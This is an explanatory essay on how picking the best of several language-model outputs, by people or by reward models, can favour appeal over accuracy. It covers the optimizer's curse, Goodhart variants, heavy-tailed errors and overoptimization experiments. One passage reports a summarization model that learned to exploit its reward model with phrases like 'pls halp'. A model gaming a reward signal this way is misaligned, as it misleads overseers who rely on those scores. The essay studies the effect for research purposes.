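# Choosing among language-model outputs: how human selection can favour appeal over accuracy

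## What it means to choose among a model's outputs

A language model is a computer program that continues text from a prompt, the opening words a user supplies. Because the same prompt usually produces a different continuation each time, many users generate several and keep the one they like best. Each continuation is called a sample, and a person who generates several samples and chooses which to keep, continue or show is called a curator.

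People choose among a language model's outputs, usually without thinking of it as curation, when they press "regenerate" because they dislike a chatbot's answer, ask for five opening paragraphs of a novel and use the third, or run a prompt a dozen times and put the most striking result on a slide. *Choice Over Control* (2023) reports a study in which people wrote short creative and argumentative pieces with a language model. Participants generally preferred choosing among several suggestions to writing instructions, which one called "long winded and onerous". They accepted the model's text most often when the interface offered several suggestions at once, and adding instructions did not raise the acceptance rate. Choosing takes little effort, since most people find it easier to know what they like than to specify it beforehand.

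Whether it helps to keep the best of several outputs depends on how closely the curator's liking for an output matches what they want from it. A curator who wants accuracy may prefer a passage that is beautifully written but wrong.

### Why one prompt gives many texts

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and the like. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's function as predicting which tokens are most likely to come next in a sequence, if the sequence comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens so far. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.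 A paragraph takes a hundred or so of these draws.

If the likeliest token had a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, a sample would take the likeliest token at every step with probability $0.9^{100}$, about 3 times in 100,000. In real text, the probabilities vary more from step to step. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) notes that at some points there is essentially one correct continuation, and the model puts more than 99% of the probability on a single token. At other points the probability is spread over many tokens, and samples diverge there. The paper describes the possible texts as a tree with the prompt at its root.

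Users can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the output should never change, but in practice it does. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large Qwen3 model and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the sum. When the team fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism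 in LLM Inference* (2025) adds that the number and version of the processors matter too. In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy.

Regenerating a reply draws a new sample rather than taking a second look at a settled thought. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name an entirely different object that also fits every earlier answer. The chatbot had not chosen an object beforehand and generated one only when the person asked for the answer. They concede that a chatbot could avoid this by recording an object in a hidden note at the start.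 Similarly, when a curator regenerates an explanation, both versions may fit the conversation so far, but that alone gives no reason to trust either.

### Base models and approval-trained models

A model's samples depend on how the developer trained it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, developers usually begin with pre-training, in which they feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The result is a base model, which for text means a model trained only to predict text. A base model has no particular tendency to be helpful. If a document opens with a question, a correct answer is only one of many ways the text might continue.

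Next, in post-training, developers can use reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewarding the model for outputs that fit people's preferences and penalising it for those that do not. An approval-trained model has had this kind of training, so it produces outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Developers also use verifiable rewards, mainly for mathematics and code, where the reward depends on whether the answer passes a check for correctness. One model can go through both kinds of training. A curator who picks the outputs they like from an approval-trained model is therefore choosing among texts that training has already pushed towards being liked.

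### Picking paragraph by paragraph

The forum post *Cyborgism* (Nicholas Kees and Janus, 2023) gives an unusually detailed account of heavy curation. It proposes that AI-safety researchers steer language models by hand instead of delegating their work to autonomous agents. In an appendix, the pseudonymous researcher Janus describes working with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

Janus started on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was then the only public way to use GPT-3, and soon found that a few retries usually produced something far better than the model's first output. Each retry took about 15 seconds. Often several continuations seemed worth following, but the game could not store branches, so Janus saved them in linked documents and later in a diagramming app. Janus then used a home-made web page that ran many copies of the game in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations side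 by side. After OpenAI gave Janus direct access to the model, Janus built Loom, an interface that keeps every continuation in a tree and lets the user generate more from any point.

Janus calls the method "manual iterative rejection sampling". In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing candidates and discarding those that fail a test. Here the test is whether the text satisfies Janus, who generates continuations until one does. This takes fewer than five on average in some situations and more than a hundred in others. If one continuation in ten is good enough, finding one takes ten draws on average. Janus then repeats the process at a new point on the chosen branch, usually no more than a paragraph further on. The largest of the resulting trees has about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch has about 300, or 3% of the total.

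Janus writes very little by hand, adding half a sentence here and a single word there, and controls the text mostly through selection. Selection gives more control than it might seem, because a curator can select for anything that varies between samples, including quality, tone, the direction of a story, and which invented facts become part of it. A curator who reads five candidates for each paragraph of a twenty-paragraph essay reads 100 paragraphs and keeps 20, and the essay's readers see only that one route out of $5^{20}$ (about 95 trillion) possible routes.

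Seeing the rejected branches gives the curator some protection. In the discussion under *Cyborgism*, Janus remarks that having many continuations in view at once shows how arbitrary any one of them is, and makes the model's statements less affecting than the same words would be from a person. Even so, Janus reports having been almost convinced at various points that someone was upgrading the model. Reynolds and McDonell tested a tree-shaped writing tool on five users and found that people could get coherent and interesting passages "through curation alone", but that an interface which made generating easy and editing hard encouraged them to rely almost entirely on the model's text.

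All this is one enthusiast's account of a model several generations old, and nobody compared the kept texts with the discarded ones. Janus says that GPT-3 had not directly helped much with alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), and that the benefit came mostly from learning how such models behave.

The main text of *Cyborgism* gives a reason why the method should work. A company that sells a chatbot to the public has to raise the quality of its worst outputs, so it wants little variation. A curator cares about the best outputs, even rare ones, and so gains from variation, which is why Janus works almost exclusively with base models. The argument is sound if the curator can recognise the best output. That is a mild requirement for a ghost story, but when the output is a claim about how the brain works, recognising a good one is most of the difficulty.

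### Appeal, accuracy and the proxy between them

A sample's appeal is how good it seems to the curator, the person choosing. Its accuracy is whether what it says is true or correct, as judged by a check that does not depend on its appeal. Curators select on appeal because they can judge it as soon as they have read the text, while accuracy may take hours of research to establish. When a curator wants accuracy but selects on appeal, appeal is a proxy, meaning a measure used in place of the thing wanted because it is easier to observe.

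AI developers face a more formal version of the same problem. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* starts with two qualities its researchers would like to optimise, the helpfulness of a response and the factual accuracy of a claim. Judging either requires a person to check carefully, which is slow and expensive. So the researchers train a second model, called a reward model, on human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer, and they use its score as a proxy for these qualities. The simplest way to apply the score is best-of-n, which means drawing n samples and keeping the one with the highest score.

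This procedure raises the concern described by Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A school judged on exam results may start teaching to the exam, and the results then become a worse measure of what its pupils know. With reward models, the worry is that selecting hard on the score will pick out samples that score well for reasons unrelated to quality. OpenAI's researchers could study this cleanly, including mathematically, because they chose a setting where they could compare the score with the true objective.

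A reward model stands in for human preferences, which in turn stand in for helpfulness and truth. OpenAI acknowledges in one sentence of its post that human preferences can also fail to measure what people really care about, then sets the issue aside. That is a fair simplification in a piece about the mathematics of selection, but it leaves out a curator's main problem. A person picking by eye uses no reward model, so the only gap is the one between their preferences and what is helpful and true. Someone who draws eight explanations of inflation and keeps the one that feels most illuminating is running best-of-8, with their own sense of illumination as the score.

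The comparison is not exact. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, while a person tires and changes standards as they read more samples. Janus also draws samples until one satisfies, rather than fixing n beforehand and taking the top scorer. The most important difference is that a person can stop and look something up, replacing the proxy with a check. People may not do this often, since picking by feel is popular largely because it saves them that effort.

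The effect of picking by appeal depends on how closely appeal and accuracy go together, which can vary with the kind of text. If the more appealing samples are also more often right, picking by appeal improves accuracy. If the two are unrelated, the chosen sample is no more likely to be true than one picked at random, but it will look better, and the curator may well trust it more. If false samples are more appealing, picking by appeal reduces accuracy, and the reduction grows with the number of samples.

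### When appeal is the goal

Choosing by appeal matters little in fiction, verse, slogans and questions of style, where appeal is the main goal. The curator's taste still stands in for that of the eventual readers, but misjudging their taste leads to a dull story, not a false belief. When a curator chooses among research ideas, explanations or factual claims, appeal stands in for truth, and a poor choice can leave the curator believing something false.

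A curator is selecting for accuracy, and not only for appeal, if they would discard a sample on learning that it was false. In the AI Dungeon period, Janus ran what the appendix calls historical simulations, and retried, cut short or edited continuations that spoiled the personalities or the spirit of the age. A passage kept this way succeeds as fiction even if it puts a battle in the wrong decade. A student who kept the same passage as an account of the period would have selected it for period flavour and might mistake that for knowledge. Janus later used largely the same way of choosing in research on alignment concepts, often placing the concepts inside an invented story or comment thread and letting the model continue from there.

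Research ideas are hard to judge because nobody can immediately look up whether one is right. Janus mentions a running joke in which a collaborator suggests an idea and Janus replies that GPT suggested it days, weeks or months ago, and says this is "basically true". This is some evidence that the curated samples contained ideas a competent person would also reach. But the joke leaves out the appealing ideas that no collaborator ever reached, and we can't tell from it how the matched ideas fared once somebody tried them.

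## What picking the best of n samples can gain, and when it backfires

A small statistical model estimates how much accuracy a curator gains by drawing twenty samples instead of two. Changing its assumptions one at a time shows when the gain shrinks and when it becomes a loss.

### Appeal and accuracy as two bell curves

We give every sample two scores, $A$ for its appeal and $Q$ for its accuracy, which might be the share of its claims that are true. We assume that each score follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) across all the samples a model might generate from one prompt. We scale both scores so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 1. A sample with an appeal of 1 is then more appealing than about 84% of the others.

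The correlation $r$ measures how closely the two scores go together. At $r = 1$ the curator ranks samples exactly as a perfect check would, and at $r = 0$ their liking carries no information about accuracy. In between, accuracy has a part that shows in the appeal and a part that does not:

$$Q = rA + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

Here $E$ is another normal score, independent of appeal, which stands for everything about a sample's accuracy that the curator cannot sense.

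Now the curator draws $n$ samples and keeps the most appealing. This favours high values of $A$ but leaves the average of $E$ at 0, so the expected accuracy of the pick is $r M_n$. Here $M_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four samples, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

When $r = 0.5$, the curator prefers the more accurate of two samples two times in three. Their pick from ten samples has an average appeal of 1.54 and an average accuracy of 0.77. For a hundred samples, these averages are 2.51 and 1.25. Average accuracy keeps rising with $n$, but more and more slowly. Going from one sample to four adds 0.51, slightly more than the 0.48 added by going from ten to a hundred.

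Better judgment can reduce the number of samples needed. A curator with $r = 0.8$ gets an average accuracy of 1.23 from ten samples, almost what a curator with $r = 0.5$ gets from a hundred. Individual picks vary a good deal. At $r = 0.5$, about one in five best-of-10 picks and one in twelve best-of-100 picks are less accurate than the model's average sample.

### The optimizer's curse

A curator who treats their liking as a direct measure of accuracy overestimates the pick by $(1-r)M_n$. At $r = 0.5$ the pick looks twice as good as it is, and the overestimate is 0.77 for ten samples and 1.25 for a hundred. Drawing more samples improves the chosen text but also increases the overestimate. Someone who read a single sample without choosing would judge its accuracy correctly on average.

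Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, there are three options, each truly worth 0, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

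The disappointment shrinks as the options move apart, because a clearly better option usually wins on merit. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the paper replaced the original figures for this effect, which a simulation error had made too small. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates it by 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed. At three standard deviations, the chooser is right 98% of the time and overestimates by 0.07. The overestimate is largest when options are close in quality, as samples from one model and one prompt are likely to be.

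In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician who had independently published a similar analysis stresses that the optimizer's mistake is believing an inflated estimate, not making a bad choice. The post's author agrees with a reader who compares this to the winner's curse, in which the lowest of several bidders for a contract has probably underestimated the cost and will probably lose money.

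Both analyses use Bayesian methods to correct the estimates, pulling each one towards the value of a typical option, and pulling noisier estimates further. In the normal model this means multiplying appeal by $r$, so an appeal of 2.51 becomes an expected accuracy of 1.25. Using the same $r$ for every sample leaves their order unchanged, but the order can change if the curator judges some samples more accurately than others. Suppose a curator who knows chemistry ($r = 0.8$) but little medieval law ($r = 0.3$) finds an answer about law slightly more appealing than one about chemistry (1.5 against 1.2). The expected accuracies are 0.45 for the law answer and 0.96 for the chemistry answer, so the chemistry answer is the better choice. Curators can apply this correction only if they know their own $r$, which takes some checking.

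Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use an equivalent model, in which a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise. They prove that if both are normally distributed, true quality accounts on average for a fixed fraction of a score's excess over its mean. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise, which is a quarter at $r = 0.5$. On this scale, the best of ten samples scores 3.08 above the mean on average, with 0.77 from true quality and 2.31 from noise. The gain in quality is the same as before, because changing a score's units doesn't change which sample scores highest.

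If independent normal noise were the only problem, choosing outputs with higher scores would always increase true quality. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality eventually fell, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

### When accuracy falls as n grows

An answer is often simply right or wrong. Suppose half of a model's samples are right and half wrong, and the wrong ones are on average 0.5 standard deviations more appealing, perhaps because an explanation that ignores inconvenient facts can be neater. A curator draws two samples and keeps the more appealing one. Both are right a quarter of the time, and both are wrong a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, one is right and one is wrong, and the curator keeps the right one only 36% of the time. The kept sample is therefore right 43% of the time, compared with 50% if the curator had kept the first sample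 without reading either.

The general formula for the share of right picks is

$$P_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} p\,f_R(a)\,\bigl[\,p\,F_R(a) + (1-p)\,F_W(a)\bigr]^{n-1}\,da$$

where $p$ is the share of right samples that the model generates, $f_R(a)$ is the density of right samples at appeal $a$, and $F_R(a)$ and $F_W(a)$ are the shares of right and wrong samples less appealing than $a$. The term $p\,f_R(a)$ measures how often a sample is both right and has appeal $a$. The square bracket is the probability that another sample, right or wrong, is less appealing than that, and the power $n-1$ applies the condition to all the other samples. The factor $n$ is there because any of the $n$ samples could be the winner, and the integral adds up the cases over every level of appeal. If right and wrong samples are equally appealing, the formula reduces to $p$, and picking makes no difference.

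At large $n$, the share of right picks depends on the mix of right and wrong among the most appealing samples. In the example, there are $e^{0.5a - 0.125}$ wrong samples for each right one at appeal $a$. This ratio is 1 at an appeal of 0.25, 2.4 at 2, and about 4 at 3. As $n$ grows, the winner's appeal rises, so the share of right picks slowly tends to zero.

Accuracy can also rise before it falls as n grows. Suppose instead that the wrong samples are on average 0.5 *less* appealing than the right ones, but their appeal varies more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. Many of the wrong samples are then clearly unappealing, while a few are extremely appealing. A curator choosing between two samples does better than chance because the clearly unappealing ones lose. A curator choosing among a hundred usually picks one of the extremely appealing wrong ones. If half the samples are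 right, the two cases compare as follows.

| Samples drawn | Right picks if wrong samples are more appealing on average | Right picks if wrong samples are less appealing on average but vary more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 43% | 55% |
| 5 | 36% | 54% |
| 10 | 32% | 48% |
| 100 | 22% | 23% |

The right-hand column shows the more dangerous case, because a curator who tested their judgment on pairs of samples would correctly conclude that picking helps, and might then draw a hundred samples. Something similar happens with reward models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had one choose among a small language model's answers to school mathematics problems. The share of correct answers peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per problem.

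### Errors of judgment with heavy tails

In both of those examples, the curator's errors depend on whether the sample is right. Picking can also stop working when the errors are unrelated to quality, if they are sometimes enormous. Appeal is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the curator's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value rises. Wealth is heavy-tailed, with many people having far more than ten times the average, whereas adult height is light-tailed and nobody is ten times as tall as the average.

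Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explain why the effect of selecting for a high score depends on the tails of its two parts, quality $V$ and error $X$. Normal distributions thin out very fast: of the draws at least 4 standard deviations above the average, fewer than 1% reach 5. If both parts are normal, a very high total therefore most likely combines a fairly high $V$ with a fairly high $X$. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a value that is already extreme is much more likely to be more extreme still. A very high total then comes almost entirely from one part, which is nearly always the error if the error has the heavier tail. In their worked example, expected quality rises with a little selection, then falls back, and in the limit returns to where it started.

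Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, $V$ has a finite average, and the tail of $X$ is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of $V$, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

As the curator raises the appeal $t$ that a sample must reach, the average quality of accepted samples returns to that of an unselected sample. If the error has a tail lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, this average instead grows without limit. The proof covers a curator who sets a threshold and draws samples until one reaches it, as Janus did with GPT-3.

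Thomas and Kwa call a loss of all the gains *catastrophic*, and one reader of their post objected that ending up where you started is not very bad. They replied that nothing worse is possible when error and quality are independent, and that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", where a model loses one skill completely while learning another. The result is worse than it sounds for a curator, who also ends up extremely impressed by the pick. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows a related result for power laws, a common type of heavy tail. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring samples, so liking one of them more is a sign that it is worse.

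Picking the best of many samples works well if true quality has a heavier tail than the curator's errors, because a very high score then comes almost entirely from quality. This may be true for someone looking for a rare brilliant idea, if brilliant ideas exceed ordinary ones by much more than the curator's enthusiasm can inflate the score of a dull one. Thomas and Kwa discuss a similar case, in which a procedure draws random documents until one earns a high human rating as a plan for AI alignment. They do not know whether the quality of such plans has heavy tails, and recommend making the rating errors light-tailed to be safe.

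Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of two reward models. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. Results on random strings of tokens were less clear. Kwa and colleagues take the roughly normal scores as evidence, though not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues had found it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality.

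In their example, quality is standard normal. The curator's error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 for middling samples, those with quality between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. This curator judges the best and worst samples perfectly and has no systematic bias. Even so, the average quality of accepted samples tends to zero as the bar rises, because a sample can reach a very high score only through a large error, and only middling samples have errors. Selecting hard would work if every sample had errors of that size, independent of quality, so judging excellent samples more accurately makes the outcome worse.

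I do not think this is a far-fetched picture of a reader.

 An expert may recognise outstanding and hopeless work at a glance and still be erratic about the competent middle, where most samples fall.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a proxy can fail into four kinds, each with its own cause. Only some of them can affect a person who filters the output of a fixed model.

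Regressional Goodhart is the same effect as the optimizer's curse. Selecting on an imperfect measure partly selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this unavoidable, and it affects every curator with $r$ below 1. It is also the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to allow for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, recommends a Bayesian correction, which here means multiplying by $r$.

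Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy proved reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. A curator's sense of what sounds knowledgeable comes mostly from people's writing, and people usually need some knowledge to write fluent, specific prose on a technical subject. The most fluent of a hundred samples may be well outside that experience. This risk is hard for a curator to notice because it doesn't show up in a few ordinary samples.

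Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Suppose answers with many precise dates tend to be more accurate, because the model produces both when its training data covered the subject well. Picking the answer with the most dates is then reasonable. Telling the model to include more dates is an intervention, and the model will then produce them whether or not it has good information. Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, distinguishes causal Goodhart by whether the effect goes away when one only samples cases with a high proxy value. Curators who only filter therefore avoid this problem, but they can run into it if they edit the text to read better or rewrite the prompt to ask for deeper insight.

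Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals that takes the curator's proxy into account. Filtering a base model's outputs does not create this problem, because the model does not adapt to the person choosing among them. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which the other agent selects first, knowing what the later chooser will look for. A developer who trains a model for human approval has already selected on much the same measure as the curator, though the developer is not necessarily working against the curator.

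### How hard a curator selects

Comparing curators who work differently takes a common measure of how far their choosing shifts the text. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the probability that the model generates the text $x$, and $P(x)$ is the probability that the curator ends up keeping it. The divergence is the curator's selection pressure, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero for a curator who keeps whatever comes first, and it grows as the curator favours texts that the model rarely generates.

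For best-of-$n$ the sum has a simple answer. Let $u$ be the share of the model's samples that are less appealing than a given one. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 on this scale, while the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. As long as samples do not tie, the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\bigl(n u^{n-1}\bigr)\,du = \log n - 1 + \frac{1}{n}$$

This gives 0.81 nats for 5 samples, 3.6 for 100 and about 10 for 60,000. Because the pressure grows with the logarithm of $n$, a person who reads every sample can apply only a limited amount. OpenAI reports that, in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning on its reward models began to lower the true objective at roughly 10 nats.

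However, selection can lower accuracy even when the number of nats is small. The formula does not depend on what the curator finds appealing, so an expert and someone who picks the sample with the longest words produce the same number of nats when they choose from ten. In the example where wrong samples are more appealing on average, accuracy falls from 50% to 43% at two samples, which is 0.19 nats. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement.

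If a curator keeps drawing until a sample is good enough, the pressure is the negative logarithm of the probability that a sample passes. When one sample in ten passes, the pressure is 2.30 nats, compared with 1.40 for picking the best of ten, although both methods take ten draws on average. The pressure is higher because the best of ten may come from a poor batch, while a curator who keeps drawing never has to accept a poor sample.

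*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models quality as a set of independent normal scores and proves that $K$ nats of selection pressure can raise average quality by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. For the best of ten samples, this limit is 1.67 standard deviations. A perfect judge in the normal model gains 1.54, so best-of-$n$ uses its selection pressure efficiently. The gain is also limited by how much the judge has learned. If the judge's knowledge of quality comes from $M$ comparisons between responses, the gain cannot exceed $\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ standard deviations, where $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to the prompt. The judges in the paper were reward models. If people are limited in the same way, a curator who has checked few claims in a field will soon reach a point where further samples add appeal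 but no accuracy.

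## What happens when a reward model does the picking

Most curators read a handful of samples for each prompt, though Janus sometimes read more than a hundred. A reward model can score tens of thousands, so experiments with reward models show what happens when selection goes much further than a person could take it. To tell whether such hard selection does harm, researchers need to know the true quality of every pick, and paying people to judge so many would cost too much. Gao and colleagues used a second model as the judge instead.

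### A large model in place of people

They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns in training) as the truth by definition, and called it the "gold" reward model. A language model wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. The team used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept another 10,000 for testing. Each proxy then picked the response it scored highest out of n responses to a prompt, and the team recorded the gold score of its picks as n grew.

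On average, the gold score of the proxy's picks rose at first and later fell, while the score the proxy gave them kept rising.

The paper shows a proxy's picks for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" On both scales, 0 is the average response.

| Samples drawn | The proxy's pick | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
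| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The pick was right with ten samples and wrong with every larger batch. Results from a single question are jagged, and the rise and fall is much smoother across many questions. In the last row, the gold model scored the pothole, a wrong answer, above the sponge, the right one. This experiment treats gold scores as the "truth", but they are a large reward model's ratings and can also differ from accuracy.

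### The fitted law and its peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the selection pressure in nats. For best-of-n a simple formula fitted well:

$$\text{gold}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here $a$ is the initial slope of the gold score, and $b$ sets how quickly that slope falls. The slope at distance $d$ is $a - 2bd$, so the score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, where the gain is $a^2/(4b)$. (Under the fitted law, $a/(2b)$ is the position of the maximum, though a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at $d = a/b$, which is twice the distance to the peak and so four times the pressure in nats.

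The team found the formula by trying different functional forms on data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. They did not derive the formula, but predicting new results is better evidence for it than fitting existing data.

Because pressure grows with the logarithm of n, the gold score rises quickly over the first few samples and falls slowly after its peak. For a proxy whose gold score peaks at 100 samples, the formula gives 66% of the best possible gain at four samples and 86% at ten. Past the peak, 1,000 samples still keep 92% of the gain and 60,000 keep 56%. Under this law, a curator who draws ten samples instead of a hundred loses little of the gain and has far less to read.

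Gao and colleagues link the two constants to two kinds of Goodhart effect. The proxy's own score rises roughly in proportion to $d$, with a slope steeper than $a$. They read the difference between these slopes as regressional Goodhart, the ordinary loss from selecting on a noisy measure. They attribute $b$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

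OpenAI reported reaching roughly 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective fell. Best-of-n reaches 10 nats at about 60,000 samples per prompt, but it needs fewer nats both to improve the true objective and to overshoot. With the same reward model, the true objective would therefore tend to start falling well before 60,000 samples.

In an earlier summarization project at OpenAI, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained a language model against a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, and varied how strongly they penalised the language model for moving away from its starting point. As they relaxed the penalty, the reward model's scores for the summaries kept rising, but human readers liked the summaries more at first and then less. The most heavily optimised summaries were full of tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp", which the reward model scored highly.

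### How a better-informed scorer moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. As the number of parameters grew, the constants $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly and $b$ shrank, so the gold score of the picks held up under more selection pressure. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a clear improvement.

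Gao and colleagues compared responses from language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from selection because its responses were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same selection pressure. This is weak evidence that the best point to stop selecting depends mainly on the scorer, not on the size of the model writing the responses, since they tested only two sizes.

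They could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons the scorer has learned from and $K$ the selection pressure in nats. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

This limit is the lower of the two given earlier, one from selection pressure and one from the data. The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and the scorer has no information about any others, so the picker cannot do better than the best relevant response among those covered. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve lies at most about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average. The paper also constructs a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the combined limit.

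In practice, the pressure is worth raising to about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of relevant comparisons. Since the pressure of best-of-n is about $\log n - 1$, the number of samples worth drawing grows in proportion to $M$. The gain grows far more slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 user prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, generated 600 responses to each, and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They then trained proxies on growing portions of this data and used each one to pick from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any n.

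These peaks followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation between peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. But plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so that proxy's results don't distinguish the two, though the square root fit better for the larger proxies. The fits of 97% to 99% reported in the abstract come only from the runs with error-free labels. When the team made the gold model's choices random in close cases, which changed about a third of the labels, the fits dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%. The experiment supports rapidly diminishing returns from extra data more firmly than it supports the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

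### Scorers that allow for their own errors

A reward model's mistakes do the most damage when it gives a very high score to a response it has little basis for scoring. Two groups have tried to lower the scores of such responses before picking one.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting state. They tried three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest works as long as at least one of the five models does not overrate the response. Averaging is less protective because one very high score can make a bad response rank first.

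Coste and colleagues copied the gold-model design but also ran a version with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, because human annotators agree with one another only about 60% to 75% of the time. They picked the best response from as many as 12,500. The gold score never started to fall when they used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but it did with the plain average when the labels contained errors. Combining reward models improved the final gold score over a single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with faulty ones.

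The five models learned from the same labels, so their scores will all reflect any mistake that annotators make consistently. Combining the scores reduces errors caused by random differences in training, but it does not correct this shared bias.

Yu and colleagues penalise unfamiliar text instead. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on responses unlike those it trained on, so its error indicates how unusual a response is. They subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score and call the approach "caution".

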